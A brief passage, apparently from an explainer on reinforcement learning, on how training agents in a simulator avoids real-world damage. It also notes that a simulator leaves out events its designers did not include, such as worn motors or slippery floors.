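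Training in a simulator avoids this damage. Siew and colleagues train their agent in one because real server failures are expensive, then use the finished policy on the real system. But a simulator covers only the events its designers included. If it leaves out worn motors or slippery floors, more exploration in the simulator won't teach the agent to cope with them.
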